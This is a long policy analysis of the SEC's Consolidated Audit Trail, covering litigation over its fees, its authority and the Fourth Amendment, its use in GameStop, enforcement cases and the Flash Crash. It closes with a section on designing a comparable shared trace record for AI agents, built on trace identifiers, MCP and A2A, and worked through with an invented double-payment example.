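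Twelve Republican members of Congress dispute this. In *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress*, Cotton, Hagerty and colleagues (2026) call Section 11A the key provision and read it as a limited power over market data. The section's stated goals include efficient trading, fair competition and price information for brokers and investors. They say the SEC used the section that way for most of the past fifty years, for example to improve the public price feeds, which do not identify traders.

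This reading leaves out language that helps the SEC. The passage that lists those goals also refers to protecting investors and keeping markets fair and orderly, and "regulating" is one of the things the SROs may have to do jointly. The SROs must also enforce the law against their own members, which is hard across 27 markets and associations without shared data.

The members rely mainly on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political significance. They point to the $1 billion spent on the CAT and the tens of millions of investors it covers. They also quote the SEC's 2023 admission that it could not show "express authorization for CAT by Congress".

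The admission matters only if the CAT counts as a major question, since agencies make many lawful rules that no statute mentions. Its cost alone probably doesn't make it one. The student loan plan that the Supreme Court rejected under the major questions doctrine in 2023 would have cost about $430 billion, while the CAT's yearly budget is about $150 million. The CAT's effect on privacy is a better reason to call it major. Even without the doctrine, the SEC can no longer win by showing that its reading of an unclear statute is reasonable, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what such statutes mean.

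The opponents may also have missed the deadline to challenge the rule itself. The Exchange Act generally gives people sixty days to ask an appeals court to review an SEC rule of this kind, and the SEC adopted Rule 613 in 2012. The brokers' side has therefore raised the issue in challenges to later fee orders.

### The 2025 ruling on fees

The SEC approved its first workable funding model in September 2023, with two commissioners dissenting. The model split costs into the same thirds as the present one, but it let the SROs ask to charge their own third to their members through a new fee. That could have left brokers paying everything.

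The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities asked the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit to set the order aside, and a three-judge panel did so on 25 July 2025. The opinion in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Brasher, 2025) rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to act reasonably and explain their decisions.

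Brasher found two faults in how the SEC dealt with the SROs' third of the costs. Since 2012 the SEC had said that SROs and brokers would both fund the CAT, and it repeated this in 2023 while allowing the SROs to pass their whole share on to brokers. An agency may change its policy, but it has to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. The SEC replied that it had always let SROs recover costs from their members. Brasher answered that the SEC had allowed this on the understanding that both SROs and brokers would still pay something.

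The SEC had also failed to consider what would happen if only brokers paid. The SROs set the budget, and they have little reason to limit it if others pay. In the 2023 order, the SEC had said that the SROs would control costs because they would be paying a third, but the same order let them avoid paying that third.

The SEC argued that it could stop an unfair charge later, when an SRO filed to introduce it. Brasher gave four reasons why this was not enough:

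- An SRO's fee takes effect as soon as the SRO files it, unless the SEC suspends it.
- The SEC's review covers one SRO's fee, and does not reach the division of costs across the whole market.
- Nobody can ask a court to review an SEC decision to leave a fee alone.
- There was no past practice to go by, because only one SRO had filed to pass on its costs.

The judges also faulted the SEC for relying on an economic analysis from 2016. Brasher noted that the CAT had cost $518 million by the end of 2022, about eight times the SEC's highest estimate for building it. That comparison is probably unfair, because the total seems to include several years of running costs. But yearly running costs had also reached nearly four times the estimate, and the SEC had declined to redo its analysis.

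The judges thought the choice of remedy was close. Courts sometimes leave a flawed order in force while the agency repairs its reasoning, and Brasher thought new economic analysis might not have changed the order much. Letting the SROs pass on all their costs was a more serious flaw. Brokers would also have had no way to get their money back, because SROs have absolute immunity from lawsuits when they act as regulators. The panel set the whole order aside but delayed this until sixty days after the ruling became final, to give the SEC time to respond.

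The court did not decide whether the CAT itself was lawful, whether the challengers had raised that issue in time, or whether splitting the costs into thirds met the Exchange Act's requirement that fees be reasonable and equitably allocated. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group that campaigns against the power of federal agencies, says in *CAT's Out of Cash* that the court agreed the fees were "totally untethered from Congressional authorization", but the judges expressly avoided that question.

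### The new order and the second lawsuit

CAT LLC proposed a replacement on 5 September 2025, six weeks after the ruling. Each SRO would promise not to create a new fee to pass on its share, according to PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Overhaul Costs for Trade Audit Trail* (2025). The SEC approved the plan in March 2026 and supplied the detailed comparison of actual and estimated costs that the court had found missing. The SROs may still raise existing fees to recover their third, but must file for each increase separately, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves New Fee Model for Stock Trade Audit Trail* (2026).

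This answers the criticism of the economic analysis better than the criticism of the SROs' incentives. Raising an existing fee can have the same result as adding a new one, and most of Brasher's objections to relying on later filings seem to apply to both. The ban may still have some effect on the exchanges, because an exchange that raises its trading fees risks losing orders to a rival and may have to absorb part of the cost. FINRA has no rival and can recover the money more easily.

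The American Securities Association and Citadel returned to the Eleventh Circuit with a new petition, No. 26-10936. On 2 April 2026 they asked the court to suspend the order, and on 21 May they filed their main brief. SIFMA, the twelve members of Congress and a group of states (*ASA v. SEC Amicus Brief*, 2026) filed briefs a week later.

In the brief attached to its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026), the trade association SIFMA argues against dividing the CAT's costs into thirds. The SEC had reasoned that a trade involves a buyer, a seller and a market regulator. SIFMA replies that the number of parties to a trade has nothing to do with who caused the costs, and that other fixed shares would be just as easy to calculate. It blames the costs on the SROs, which designed the system, and on the SEC, which demanded it. This argument has considerable merit, but brokers' orders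 and quotes also add to the costs.

SIFMA argues for suspending the order, warning that brokers could pay "hundreds of millions of dollars" that they would never recover because the SROs have immunity. That figure looks too high for the near term, since brokers' planned fees for 2026 and the remaining charge for older costs total about $49 million. SIFMA also says the CAT would keep running without the fees because the SEC's plan obliges the SROs to operate it. That may be too confident, because the SROs all lent CAT LLC money before 2023 but none of them has to now.

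Cotton and colleagues also argue that the funding model is unconstitutional because it gets around Congress's exclusive powers to levy taxes and authorize federal spending. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) likewise calls the charges an "unlegislated tax." The SEC can answer that the Exchange Act expressly allows SROs to charge their members, and that the money goes to a company the SROs own, not to the Treasury. But the SEC also uses the database, and as long as private firms pay for it, Congress cannot limit what the SEC asks for by limiting its budget.

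### Why brokers have no vote

Under present law, the SEC probably cannot give brokers votes on the operating committee, even though this would be an obvious way to protect them from careless spending. The obstacle is Nasdaq v. SEC, a 2022 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington.

That case concerned the public price feeds. The SEC had ordered the exchanges and FINRA to write a new plan for running them that gave representatives of brokers, investors and other users a third of the votes on the plan's committee. Nasdaq and other exchanges objected, and the court agreed with them that Section 11A lets the SEC require SROs to act jointly with one another but not to share votes with outsiders. The section does provide for advisory committees, and brokers have an advisory role in the CAT.

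The exchanges also lost on another point, as the court allowed the SEC to give votes to groups of exchanges with the same owner instead of to each exchange. The SEC could probably do the same with the CAT. If each owner had had a single vote in April 2026, the four largest exchange groups would have held four of the ten votes instead of 21 of 27. FINRA would have gained a good deal of influence, but brokers would still have had none.

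### The challenge to the database itself

Davidson v. Atkins, which began in a federal court in Texas in April 2024, would end the CAT entirely if it succeeded. Two investors, Erik Davidson and John Restivo, sued with the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank, and want to represent investors as a class. They want the court to stop the collection, arguing that Congress never authorized the CAT and that the SEC is searching and seizing investors' records without warrants.

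The case has been on hold for much of its duration. In June 2025 the SEC asked for a pause, arguing that changes to the CAT might leave the court with nothing to decide, according to Law360's *Davidson et al v. Atkins et al*. On 7 July Judge Alan Albright agreed to pause the case until 15 January 2026, and the SEC had to report on its review of the system by then. Firms had to keep reporting to the CAT during the pause, according to National Law Review's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue* (2025).

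Two days before that deadline, the SEC approved the removal of customers' names from the CAT. The SEC also wanted more time, and Law360's *Davidson et al v. Atkins et al* (2024) reports that the think tank asked the judge to refuse it. A further stay still ran until 15 July 2026. Removing names is unlikely to end the case by itself, because the CAT still tracks each investor by a CCID.

### The Fourth Amendment argument

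The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches and seizures. Investors who challenge the CAT under it must show that they can reasonably expect their trading to stay private, even after they give an order to a broker. They must also show that collecting the data counts as a search or seizure, and that the government has no adequate excuse for collecting it without a warrant.

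Trading might be private because several years of a person's trades can reveal roughly how rich they are, when they needed cash, and what they think of their employer's prospects. Trades can also reveal religion or politics, since some people choose funds that match them. Most people would be surprised to find a neighbour reading the list, but may be less surprised that a regulator can check it for fraud.

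Investors' main difficulty is that brokers already hold the records. In United States v. Miller (1976), the Supreme Court decided that a bank customer had no Fourth Amendment protection for checks and deposit slips held by his bank, because he had voluntarily given the bank the information. In 1984, the Court used the same reasoning to decide that the SEC need not tell people under investigation that it had demanded records about them from third parties. The SEC can therefore reply that an investor tells a broker what to buy, and the broker passes the information on.

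Opponents of the CAT can point to Carpenter v. United States (2018). The police obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from his phone companies without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was a search, even though the companies held the records. The majority stressed that the records were revealing and comprehensive, and that phones produce them automatically wherever people go.

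The CAT is also comprehensive and automatic, and it collects data on everyone, whereas the police in Carpenter were interested in particular suspects. But people can avoid trading shares much more easily than carrying a phone, and the Carpenter majority said it was not overturning Miller. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit, whose decisions bind the Texas court, refused to extend Carpenter to a Bitcoin user's records at a currency exchange, which it thought were more like bank records than phone locations. Investors would have to persuade the Texas judge that a standing record of everyone's trades is different in kind from one customer's account.

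California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974) gives some support to the argument that collection alone can be a search. The Supreme Court upheld rules requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, but two justices in the majority warned that a significant extension of the reporting would raise difficult constitutional questions. The CAT has no minimum amount, and most of the orders in it are not suspicious.

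The SEC may also rely on a rule for closely regulated industries. Inspectors can search some businesses, such as gun dealers and mines, without a warrant because anyone who enters those trades expects inspections. A law that allows these searches must still serve a substantial public interest and limit what inspectors can do. In Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels are not a closely regulated industry and noted that it had recognised only four. Brokers are not among the four, although the government supervises them far more closely than hotels. The rule also concerns a business's own privacy, and a broker that agrees to be inspected does not obviously give up its customers' rights.

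If Miller applies, however, the customers have no such rights to give up. Much of the case therefore depends on how far courts are willing to extend Carpenter. The SEC has the better argument in the lower courts under these precedents. The Supreme Court would be freer to limit Miller, which Justice Gorsuch strongly criticised in his Carpenter dissent.

### What would change if the SEC ran the CAT

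In November 2026 the SEC proposed to run the CAT itself with money from Congress. This would end most of the dispute over future fees, because the SROs would no longer have a bill to divide or pass on. If the SEC recovered the money through its existing fee on sales of securities, the complaint about an unauthorized tax would be much weaker, since Congress has written that fee into law. The argument over votes would end too, because there would be no operating committee. Brokers could still argue about what they had paid before the change.

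That change could take time. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release* recommends first asking Congress for the money in the 2027 budget, then using a formal rule to make the arrangement permanent. This would end the fees sooner, but only if Congress agreed to pay.

The question of authority would be different under the proposed rule. Its number, 17a-26, suggests that the SEC would rely more on Section 17, which fits direct reporting better than Section 11A does. If Congress specifically appropriated money for the CAT, that might also help show that it approves of the program, although courts generally want clear evidence that Congress meant to authorize a program as well as pay for it. But a new rule would give opponents another sixty days to challenge the database directly, and the SEC could no longer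 argue that they should have sued in 2012.

Direct control would make the Fourth Amendment claim somewhat stronger. The SEC could now argue that private organizations collect the data. This defence is weak because they do so on its orders, and the SEC would lose it if brokers had to report to the SEC or its contractor. Miller would still protect the SEC, whoever operated the database. Public funding could also change who sues. Citadel and SIFMA's members would have less reason to keep fighting once the fees stopped, while the plaintiffs in Davidson, who object to the collection itself, would have more grounds for complaint.

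## What the record has been able to prove

Whether the CAT justifies its cost and its reach into people's trading depends on what regulators have learned from it. In its March 2026 order on fees, the SEC listed the CAT's purposes as reconstructing market events, monitoring behaviour, supporting regulatory decisions, and surveillance, investigation and enforcement. These uses require different standards of proof. A reconstruction has to put events in the right order, while surveillance only has to find trading odd enough to look into. A fraud case in court has to tie the trading to a named person and usually prove that person's state of mind. When the SEC uses the data to justify a new rule, outsiders should be able to check its analysis.

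### GameStop, January 2021

The GameStop episode was the first famous market event after brokers began reporting to the CAT. Small investors, many of them encouraging each other online, drove up the share price of GameStop, a struggling video game retailer. Several funds had sold the stock short, meaning they had borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. The SEC (2021) published its staff's report on 18 October 2021.

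The staff used CAT data to count the accounts trading GameStop. There were fewer than 10,000 a day at the start of January and nearly 900,000 on 27 January. With blue sheets, they would have had to ask every broker, and OATS did not identify customers' accounts.

The staff also found that short sellers buying back shares accounted for only a small part of all buying, although a popular explanation was that their rush to buy had pushed the price up. Their purchases coincided with some of the jumps, but the price stayed high after their effect should have faded. The staff concluded that enthusiasm for the shares had sustained the rise. Trading records support the finding about short sellers much more directly than the one about enthusiasm, because orders don't include buyers' motives.

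Even the finding about short sellers took some inference, because the CAT records whether a seller is selling short but not whether a buyer is closing a short position. The report called for better data on short selling, according to a summary by the Investment Adviser Association. In 2022 the SEC proposed making brokers mark purchases that close short positions, but it left the requirement out of the final rule a year later.

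The law firm Goodwin (2021) called the SEC's GameStop report "little more than a secondhand retelling of events" with a beginner's guide to the markets, and said two SEC commissioners were also dismayed. The report took almost nine months, while the final report on the Flash Crash took less than five, even though the staff in 2010 spent much of their time collecting data. The comparison is a little unfair, because the CAT was still incomplete in early 2021 and the SEC had less reason to hurry. Still, the GameStop report suggests that removing the work of collecting data does not by itself produce a quicker or deeper explanation.

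### Three enforcement cases

In its comments on the April 2026 concept release, Better Markets (2026) cites three cases in which the SEC credited the CAT:

| Defendants | Date of charges | What the SEC alleged | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billimek and Williams | December 2022 | Trading ahead of a large fund manager | At least $47 million |
| Stevenson | December 2024 | Spoofing | Over $380,000 |
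| Chen and Zhen | August 2025 | Insider trading in the shares of their employer's clients | Over $2 million |

Better Markets argues that the SEC could not have uncovered this misconduct without the CAT. The SEC claims less in its own announcements, and the argument is stronger for some cases than for others.

It fits Stevenson's case best. He moved the prices of thinly traded securities with orders he later cancelled. The case began in the SEC's Analysis and Detection Center, a unit that looks for suspicious trading patterns, and the SEC says staff used CAT records "to uncover" the scheme. Blue sheets would have shown his trades but not the cancelled orders that made them profitable. OATS recorded many cancelled orders, but not who had placed them.

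Stevenson sometimes traded through several brokers, which a CCID is designed to reveal, and sometimes through accounts in other people's names. A CCID cannot connect those accounts to him, because it comes from the taxpayer number of the person named on the account. Investigators would need other evidence, such as bank transfers or login records.

The argument is weaker for Chen and Zhen, who worked for a company that helped clients with their public filings and traded on at least 13 occasions before news came out. Insider trading involves completed trades, which blue sheets record. In 2015, before the CAT existed, the same SEC unit detected a case of insider trading by analysing trading data, as Carton (2015) reported. However, Fortune (2016) noted that the SEC's data mining was limited because it collected trading information only when needed. The CAT probably makes such cases quicker to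 find and lets staff search more widely for them.

### From suspicious trades to a fraud case

Billimek worked for a fund manager whose orders were often large enough to move prices. Williams, a trader of retirement age in Oregon, bought or sold the same shares shortly before the fund manager did. The SEC (2022) said its staff used the CAT to uncover the trading and work out how Williams profited from it. A central database is useful here because a program can search every account for one that repeatedly trades ahead of the same large investor, whereas with blue sheets somebody has to suspect a particular stock first.

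The complaint that the SEC (2022) filed in court never mentions the CAT. It gives this sequence for the morning of 8 July 2022, in the shares of a drinks company:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:58–9:59 | Williams exchanges texts with a prepaid phone |
| 10:00–10:32 | Williams buys 69,000 shares |
| 10:19–10:33 | More texts |
| 10:35–10:43 | The fund manager's accounts buy at least 64,343 shares |
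| 10:43 | More texts; Williams sells 69,000 shares |

Williams did this twice more that day and made about $169,900. Counting each stock at most once a day, the SEC found 1,697 cases over six years in which he opened a position before the fund manager's trades and closed it afterwards. He made money on 97% of the dollars he put into such trades. The SEC put the odds of so much overlap happening by chance at less than one in a trillion.

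That rules out luck, but it does not prove anyone tipped him off. A trader who was unusually good at spotting large buyers from public prices would also beat chance. The rest of the evidence came from outside the trading records. Somebody had activated the first of two prepaid phones on about 30 August 2016, just before Williams's success rate jumped. In five months that phone sent 1,465 texts, all but five to Williams. Its replacement was regularly in about the same place as Billimek's own phone. Williams had also transferred at least $540,000 to Billimek's bank account.

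The CAT also cannot have supplied all the trade records. Two of the complaint's five example days, in October 2016 and April 2020, came before large brokers began reporting in June 2020, so staff must have obtained the account records for those days elsewhere. The CAT may have been most useful for finding the scheme, while much of the proof came from older records and phone data.

A prosecutor who relies on CAT data has to consider whether it is correct. Regulators have charged the broker Instinet with late and inaccurate reporting of tens of billions of order events, according to Regulatory Compliance Watch. An error can mislead an automated search, but a defence lawyer may find it more easily by checking the data against the original records, which the defendant's broker has.

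### Surveillance without published results

FINRA uses the CAT far more routinely than these cases suggest. In its comments on the concept release, FINRA (2026) says it searches the data for spoofing, insider trading, front-running and manipulation across related products, such as a share and its options. It also checks whether brokers get their customers the best available terms. Examiners use the data to decide what to examine at a firm, so they have to ask the firm for less information.

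OATS could not have supported all of this. It held no options data, and FINRA had to get orders and trades from each exchange under separate agreements, then check the data and convert it to a common form. If someone traded shares to make an options position profitable, the record of the options trades could be in a different system.

FINRA says the CAT has "undoubtedly strengthened" the detection of fraud, insider trading and manipulation. This is plausible given what OATS lacked, but FINRA's discussion of market oversight doesn't include the number of cases, a comparison with the years before the CAT or a rate of false alarms. Some secrecy is reasonable because details of a surveillance program would help people evade it, but annual totals would reveal much less.

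### Evidence for new rules

In December 2022 the SEC used CAT data extensively in four proposals to change how share trading works. One would have required many small investors' orders to go through auctions. Retail brokers usually send these orders to wholesalers, firms that fill them privately. The CAT let SEC economists follow an order from the retail broker to the wholesaler and compare its price with prices on exchanges. Public statistics on each venue combine many kinds of customer, so they were much less suitable for this comparison. The SEC estimated that small investors were losing about $1.5 billion a year compared with what they would get under fuller competition.

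Nobody outside the regulators could repeat the calculation. SIFMA's *Government in the Dark* reports that the association requested anonymised data under the Freedom of Information Act in February 2023. The SEC answered that it would not start processing the request for at least three years. In March 2024, the SEC adopted one of the four proposals, which covered statistics about how well firms fill orders. It withdrew the auction proposal in June 2025.

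SIFMA's complaint is sound, although its members include firms that stood to lose from the proposals. The $1.5 billion estimate depends on which orders the economists treat as comparable, and critics need the data to test those choices. But releasing the records could expose customers, because outsiders can sometimes recognise them even without names. SIFMA offered to help design a secure way for outsiders to examine the records. The SEC could also have published its code and run other people's tests on the data.

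### Replaying 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash is a harder test of the CAT because the official explanation starts in the futures market, which the CAT does not cover. According to the final joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts at 2:32 p.m. to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An automated program sold the contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some and soon began reselling them, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

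The table takes the main steps in that account and compares them with what the CAT would hold today:

| Step in the official account | In today's CAT? |
|---|---|
| The fund group sells futures | No |
| Its program follows volume and ignores price | No |
| High-frequency traders pass futures among themselves | No |
| Other firms buy cheap futures and sell shares | Only the share sales |
| Buy orders for individual shares disappear | Yes |
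| Wholesalers stop filling small investors' orders and send them to exchanges | Yes |
| Some firms pause because they distrust the price data | The pause, but not the reason |
| Shares trade for a penny against placeholder quotes | Yes |

In the replay, staff could see within days, instead of months, which customers were selling on the stock market, which market makers had withdrawn and where each small investor's order went. They could perhaps compare the stock and futures markets by early June, once the CFTC had its futures data.

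Without the futures data, investigators using the CAT could blame the wrong trader. Suppose a trading firm notices at 2:43 p.m. that E-Mini futures have become cheap compared with shares. It buys 100 contracts for about $5.5 million and sells 50,000 shares of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, for about the same amount. The firm has taken little risk, but its sale helps spread the fall in futures prices to shares. The CAT would contain only the sale, so the firm would appear to be dumping shares in a falling market.

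An investigator would then need the futures exchange's records, and no code in them matches the firm's CCID. Someone would have to identify the firm by name in both systems and check that their clocks agreed. The SEC cannot fix this by itself, because the CFTC regulates stock-index futures.

### What the futures exchange's records made possible

The E-Mini traded on one exchange, which recorded an account code for every trade. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, uses these records to study the E-Mini on 6 May and the three days before. It sorts the 15,422 accounts that traded on 6 May by how often they traded and how large a position they kept. It classes sixteen accounts as high-frequency traders because they traded very often and rarely held much. Their trading pattern did not change when prices collapsed, which is evidence against the theory that they set off the crash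 by suddenly changing how they traded.

This study required only codes that stayed the same from one trade to the next, not names. CCIDs would allow a similar study of shares, and would cover customers who trade through several brokers.

Prosecutors also used the futures exchange's order records to build a case against Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London. The US government charged him in April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, alleging that he had used an automated program to place large sell orders in the E-Mini and keep moving them away from the market price so that they would not trade. On 6 May 2010, the program changed or replaced its orders more than 19,000 times. Emails in which Sarao asked software developers for these functions helped to show what the orders were for. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

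The official 2010 report does not mention spoofing, although the exchange already had Sarao's orders. The investigation began after a private trader studied the day's data and reported the pattern to the CFTC. A complete record made the case possible, but somebody still had to look for spoofing in it.

The guilty plea also did not establish that Sarao caused the crash. He had switched the program off by about 2:40 p.m., a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall. The role of the fund group is also in dispute. The futures exchange objected that the group's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, and that it sold more than half of them while prices were recovering. Both sides had the same trade data but disagreed about what would have happened without the sales, which the record cannot show directly.

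### Orders without the program behind them

With a full set of futures orders, an analyst could have noticed that the fund group's sales rose and fell with volume and worked out the 9% rate. The orders alone would not show whether the trader chose to ignore the price or forgot to enter a limit. To find out, investigators would need the program's settings and the trader's account of them.

The failure of Knight Capital, a large broker, on 1 August 2012 shows the same limit inside the stock market. In about 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders and more than four million trades, and the firm lost over $460 million. Today's CAT would record all of these orders and clearly identify the firm responsible, but the record could look much the same if someone at Knight had sent them deliberately. The SEC learned the cause by investigating Knight's software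 and procedures. A technician had not copied new code to one of eight servers, where a reused setting then activated an old function.

Timing can still rule out some causes. If the clocks are right, a trade at 2:46 p.m. cannot have started a fall at 2:42 p.m. Comparing a trader's results before and after an event can provide stronger evidence. If the results change abruptly on the day a prepaid phone comes into use, as Williams's roughly did, coincidence is hard to believe. In both examples, however, the investigator needs a theory, and often evidence from outside the database, to infer why events happened from the order in which they happened.

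### Whether the benefits justify the cost

Critics say the SEC has never shown that the CAT is worth its cost. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it described the benefits mostly in words and did not estimate their total value. Ten years later, the first question in its concept release was whether regulators need the CAT at all.

Michel and Kruse (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argue that regulators do not need the CAT, because they reconstructed the Flash Crash and caught those responsible with the data they already had. They propose that the SEC go to court for the records it needs in each investigation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), which campaigns against regulation, also calls the CAT an unnecessary burden on investors.

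Sarao's Flash Crash case did not rely on a stock-market database, so it does not support building one. But it did depend on a continuous record of orders that an exchange had kept before anyone suspected him, and a court order could not have produced that record if nobody had kept it. The claim that regulators reconstructed the crash is also overstated. FINRA cites the SEC's 2012 finding that the available data were not good enough to rebuild the stock market's order books accurately or completely.

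Better Markets compares the CAT's budget with the securities industry's pre-tax income of over $75 billion in 2024, and with losses from fraud. It puts those losses at more than $750 million by multiplying the 202 securities and investment fraud cases in federal sentencing data for 2025 by the median loss of $3.7 million. This shows that fraud is expensive, but the CAT's benefit comes only from preventing or exposing fraud that regulators would otherwise have missed. Many investment frauds, such as Ponzi schemes, may involve no suspicious orders on an exchange.

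The profits in the three cases that Better Markets cites add up to about $50 million, roughly a third of the CAT's initial 2026 budget. That total leaves out cases the SEC has not publicised, FINRA's work and any fraud that people did not commit because they expected to be caught. It may also include cases that older data would have exposed without the CAT. A proper estimate would have to account for all of these, and deterrence is especially hard to measure.

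Better Markets has a stronger argument against deleting data after three years, since the time limit for securities fraud cases is generally five. Much of the early data on a scheme like Williams's, which ran for six years, would have been deleted by the time anyone noticed the scheme.

Many individuals sent the SEC a form letter, *Comment on the Comprehensive Review of the Consolidated Audit Trail*, asking it to keep the CAT but reform it. The SEC seems to have agreed to both in its November 2026 proposal. It could answer more of the critics' arguments, without revealing anyone's trades, by publishing how many investigations began with the CAT, how many led to charges and how often older records would have been enough.

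## What an equivalent record for AI would have to contain

The CAT records the orders that trading programs send, but not the settings that made the programs send them. A shared record for AI would need both an agent's actions and its settings, because the settings often better explain why the agent acted as it did.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as calling tools or other agents, to complete a task. The company that sets up and uses the agent is the deployer, which usually rents the underlying model from an AI provider. In a model call, the agent's software sends text to the model and gets text back. The software then acts on the reply, for instance by sending a payment service a request to move money. The deployer, the provider and the payment service may be three different companies, each with its own log.

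Most parts of the CAT have a rough equivalent:

| In the CAT | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Task | A task has no fixed quantity or price |
| Broker | Deployer | The deployer shapes what the agent decides to do |
| Exchange | Tool host, such as a payment service, or the AI provider | The provider supplies text and may not know what happens next |
| Order event | Model call or agent action | There is no complete list of types |
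| CAT-Order-ID | Trace identifier | Companies pass it along; no central operator adds it afterwards |
| CCID | Agent identifier and user identifier | An agent has no government number |

A stock order and an AI agent's task both start with somebody's instruction, can pass through several companies, and end in completion, cancellation or failure. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different companies work together, already gives each task an ID, a state and a history, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. But investigators can easily check an order for 1,000 shares, because its trades and cancellations must add up to 1,000. They have no fixed total for a task like "find us a cheaper supplier", which can lead to any number of further tasks.

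Deployers resemble brokers in that they deal with the customer and pass work on, but roles in AI are less clearly divided. OpenAI and Anthropic both develop and deploy models, and one deployer may run a system for another, which modifies it and offers it to users.

The exchange is the hardest part to match. A trade takes place on the exchange, while an agent's action usually takes effect at a tool host. An AI provider is more like a company that supplies a broker's trading software, and such companies don't report to the CAT. But an AI record could hardly leave providers out, because they know best which version of a model answered a call. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that both deployers and tool hosts could keep logs. The deployer's log may better show how a tool affected the agent, and the tool host's may better show what the tool did.

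### Passing one identifier along

When a request moves through a large website, the first program usually creates a trace identifier and every later program passes it on. Anyone with access to the logs can then follow the request by collecting all the records that contain the identifier. FINRA CAT instead links records afterwards by matching pairs of reports.

The common format is Trace Context, from W3C, which sets technical standards for the web. Dapr's *W3C trace context overview* gives an example with a 32-character code for the whole trace and a 16-character code for the step that made the request. The next program keeps the long code and replaces the short one with its own, so the records form a tree much like the CAT's.

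Programs also need common names for what they record. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides these in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which has fields for the agent's name, ID and version, the model requested, the model that replied, and an identifier for each reply. The project still labels these conventions "Development". It moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from there by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). Support is also uneven. Greptime (2026), a software company, considers the library for OpenAI's models the most mature and reports that community libraries cover Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service.

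Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose main software packages get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement of 28 July. The new version of the protocol documents where a request should carry its trace identifier. Some developers already put it there, but traces would break if others used a different name for the field, according to the MCP proposal behind the change. Version 2 of the Python package passes the identifier on automatically, according to Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents. The download figures don't show how many MCP users keep traces.

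The same release made other kinds of tracing harder. It removed sessions, which had given related requests a common ID, and began phasing out MCP's own logging messages. The Model Context Protocol (2026) change list recommends ordinary logs or OpenTelemetry instead, and the protocol's guide for Python developers states that "nothing in-protocol replaces" the old messages. The simpler connections are easier to run at scale, but companies that want to join their records now depend more on the trace identifier.

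A2A's guidance for businesses recommends, but does not require, that agents pass trace identifiers to one another. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional A2A extension for traceability. An agent that uses it returns a list of the tools and agents it called, and the caller can include this list in its own. This would give a customer a complete history, but a supplier may not want to reveal how its agent works. A2A's design principles let agents cooperate without sharing their plans or how their tools work.

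A request can also pass from A2A to MCP on its way to a tool. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) reports developers' complaints that each layer keeps its own trace. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds a related gap in MCP, which does not readily handle a person delegating to one agent that then delegates to another.

These standards could supply the labels for a shared record, but each company still decides what to keep and whether anyone else may see it.

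### An invoice paid twice

Suppose a buyer wants 40 desk lamps. Its agent, which runs on a model from provider P1, orders them from a supplier's agent, which runs on a model from provider P2. The buyer's agent also gives the supplier's agent a code that permits charges to the buyer's account. The supplier's agent then requests $4,800 from a payment service, and the buyer pays twice.

The companies, times and identifiers below are invented. Every record also carries the same trace identifier, shortened here to 7c1e.

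| Time | Recorded by | Event | Step | Called from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Buyer | Employee asks agent to buy 40 lamps | a1 | |
| 10:00:01 | Buyer and P1 | Model call, reply R31: order from the supplier | a2 | a1 |
| 10:00:03 | Buyer | Sends order to the supplier's agent | a3 | a1 |
| 10:00:03 | Supplier | Accepts order as task T55 | b1 | a3 |
| 10:00:05 | Supplier and P2 | Model call, reply R88: charge invoice 208 | b2 | b1 |
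| 10:00:06 | Supplier | Requests $4,800 for invoice 208 | b3 | b1 |
| 10:00:09 | Supplier | Connection breaks; sends the request again | b4 | b1 |
| 10:00:37 | Payment service | Makes payment 9001, $4,800 | c1 | b3 |
| 10:00:40 | Payment service | Makes payment 9002, $4,800 | c2 | b4 |
| 10:00:41 | Supplier | Gets confirmation of payment 9002 | b4 | b1 |

The payment service spends about half a minute checking for fraud before it moves money. The supplier's software lost its connection during the check and tried again. Under MCP's July 2026 rules, a client whose connection breaks before the reply has to send a new request with a new ID. That is harmless for a web search, but a payment could go through twice unless the payment service can recognise the repeat.

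An investigator can trace payment 9001 through b3 to b1, and payment 9002 through b4 to b1, so both payments came from one task. The buyer ordered once, and reply R88 from P2's model contained only one charge request. The supplier's connecting software repeated that request. The supplier and the payment service may still argue about which of them should have prevented the second payment, but neither the buyer's agent nor either model was at fault.

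If the deployer and the provider both keep the reply's identifier, R31 or R88, a central operator can match their records, as FINRA CAT does with routed order IDs. P1 and P2 therefore don't need to receive the trace identifier.

Now suppose the supplier's software does not pass the trace identifier to the payment service. Software such as Dapr assigns a new trace identifier to a request that arrives without one, so the two payments would belong to two new traces, say 91f0 and d3a2, and their "called from" fields would be empty.

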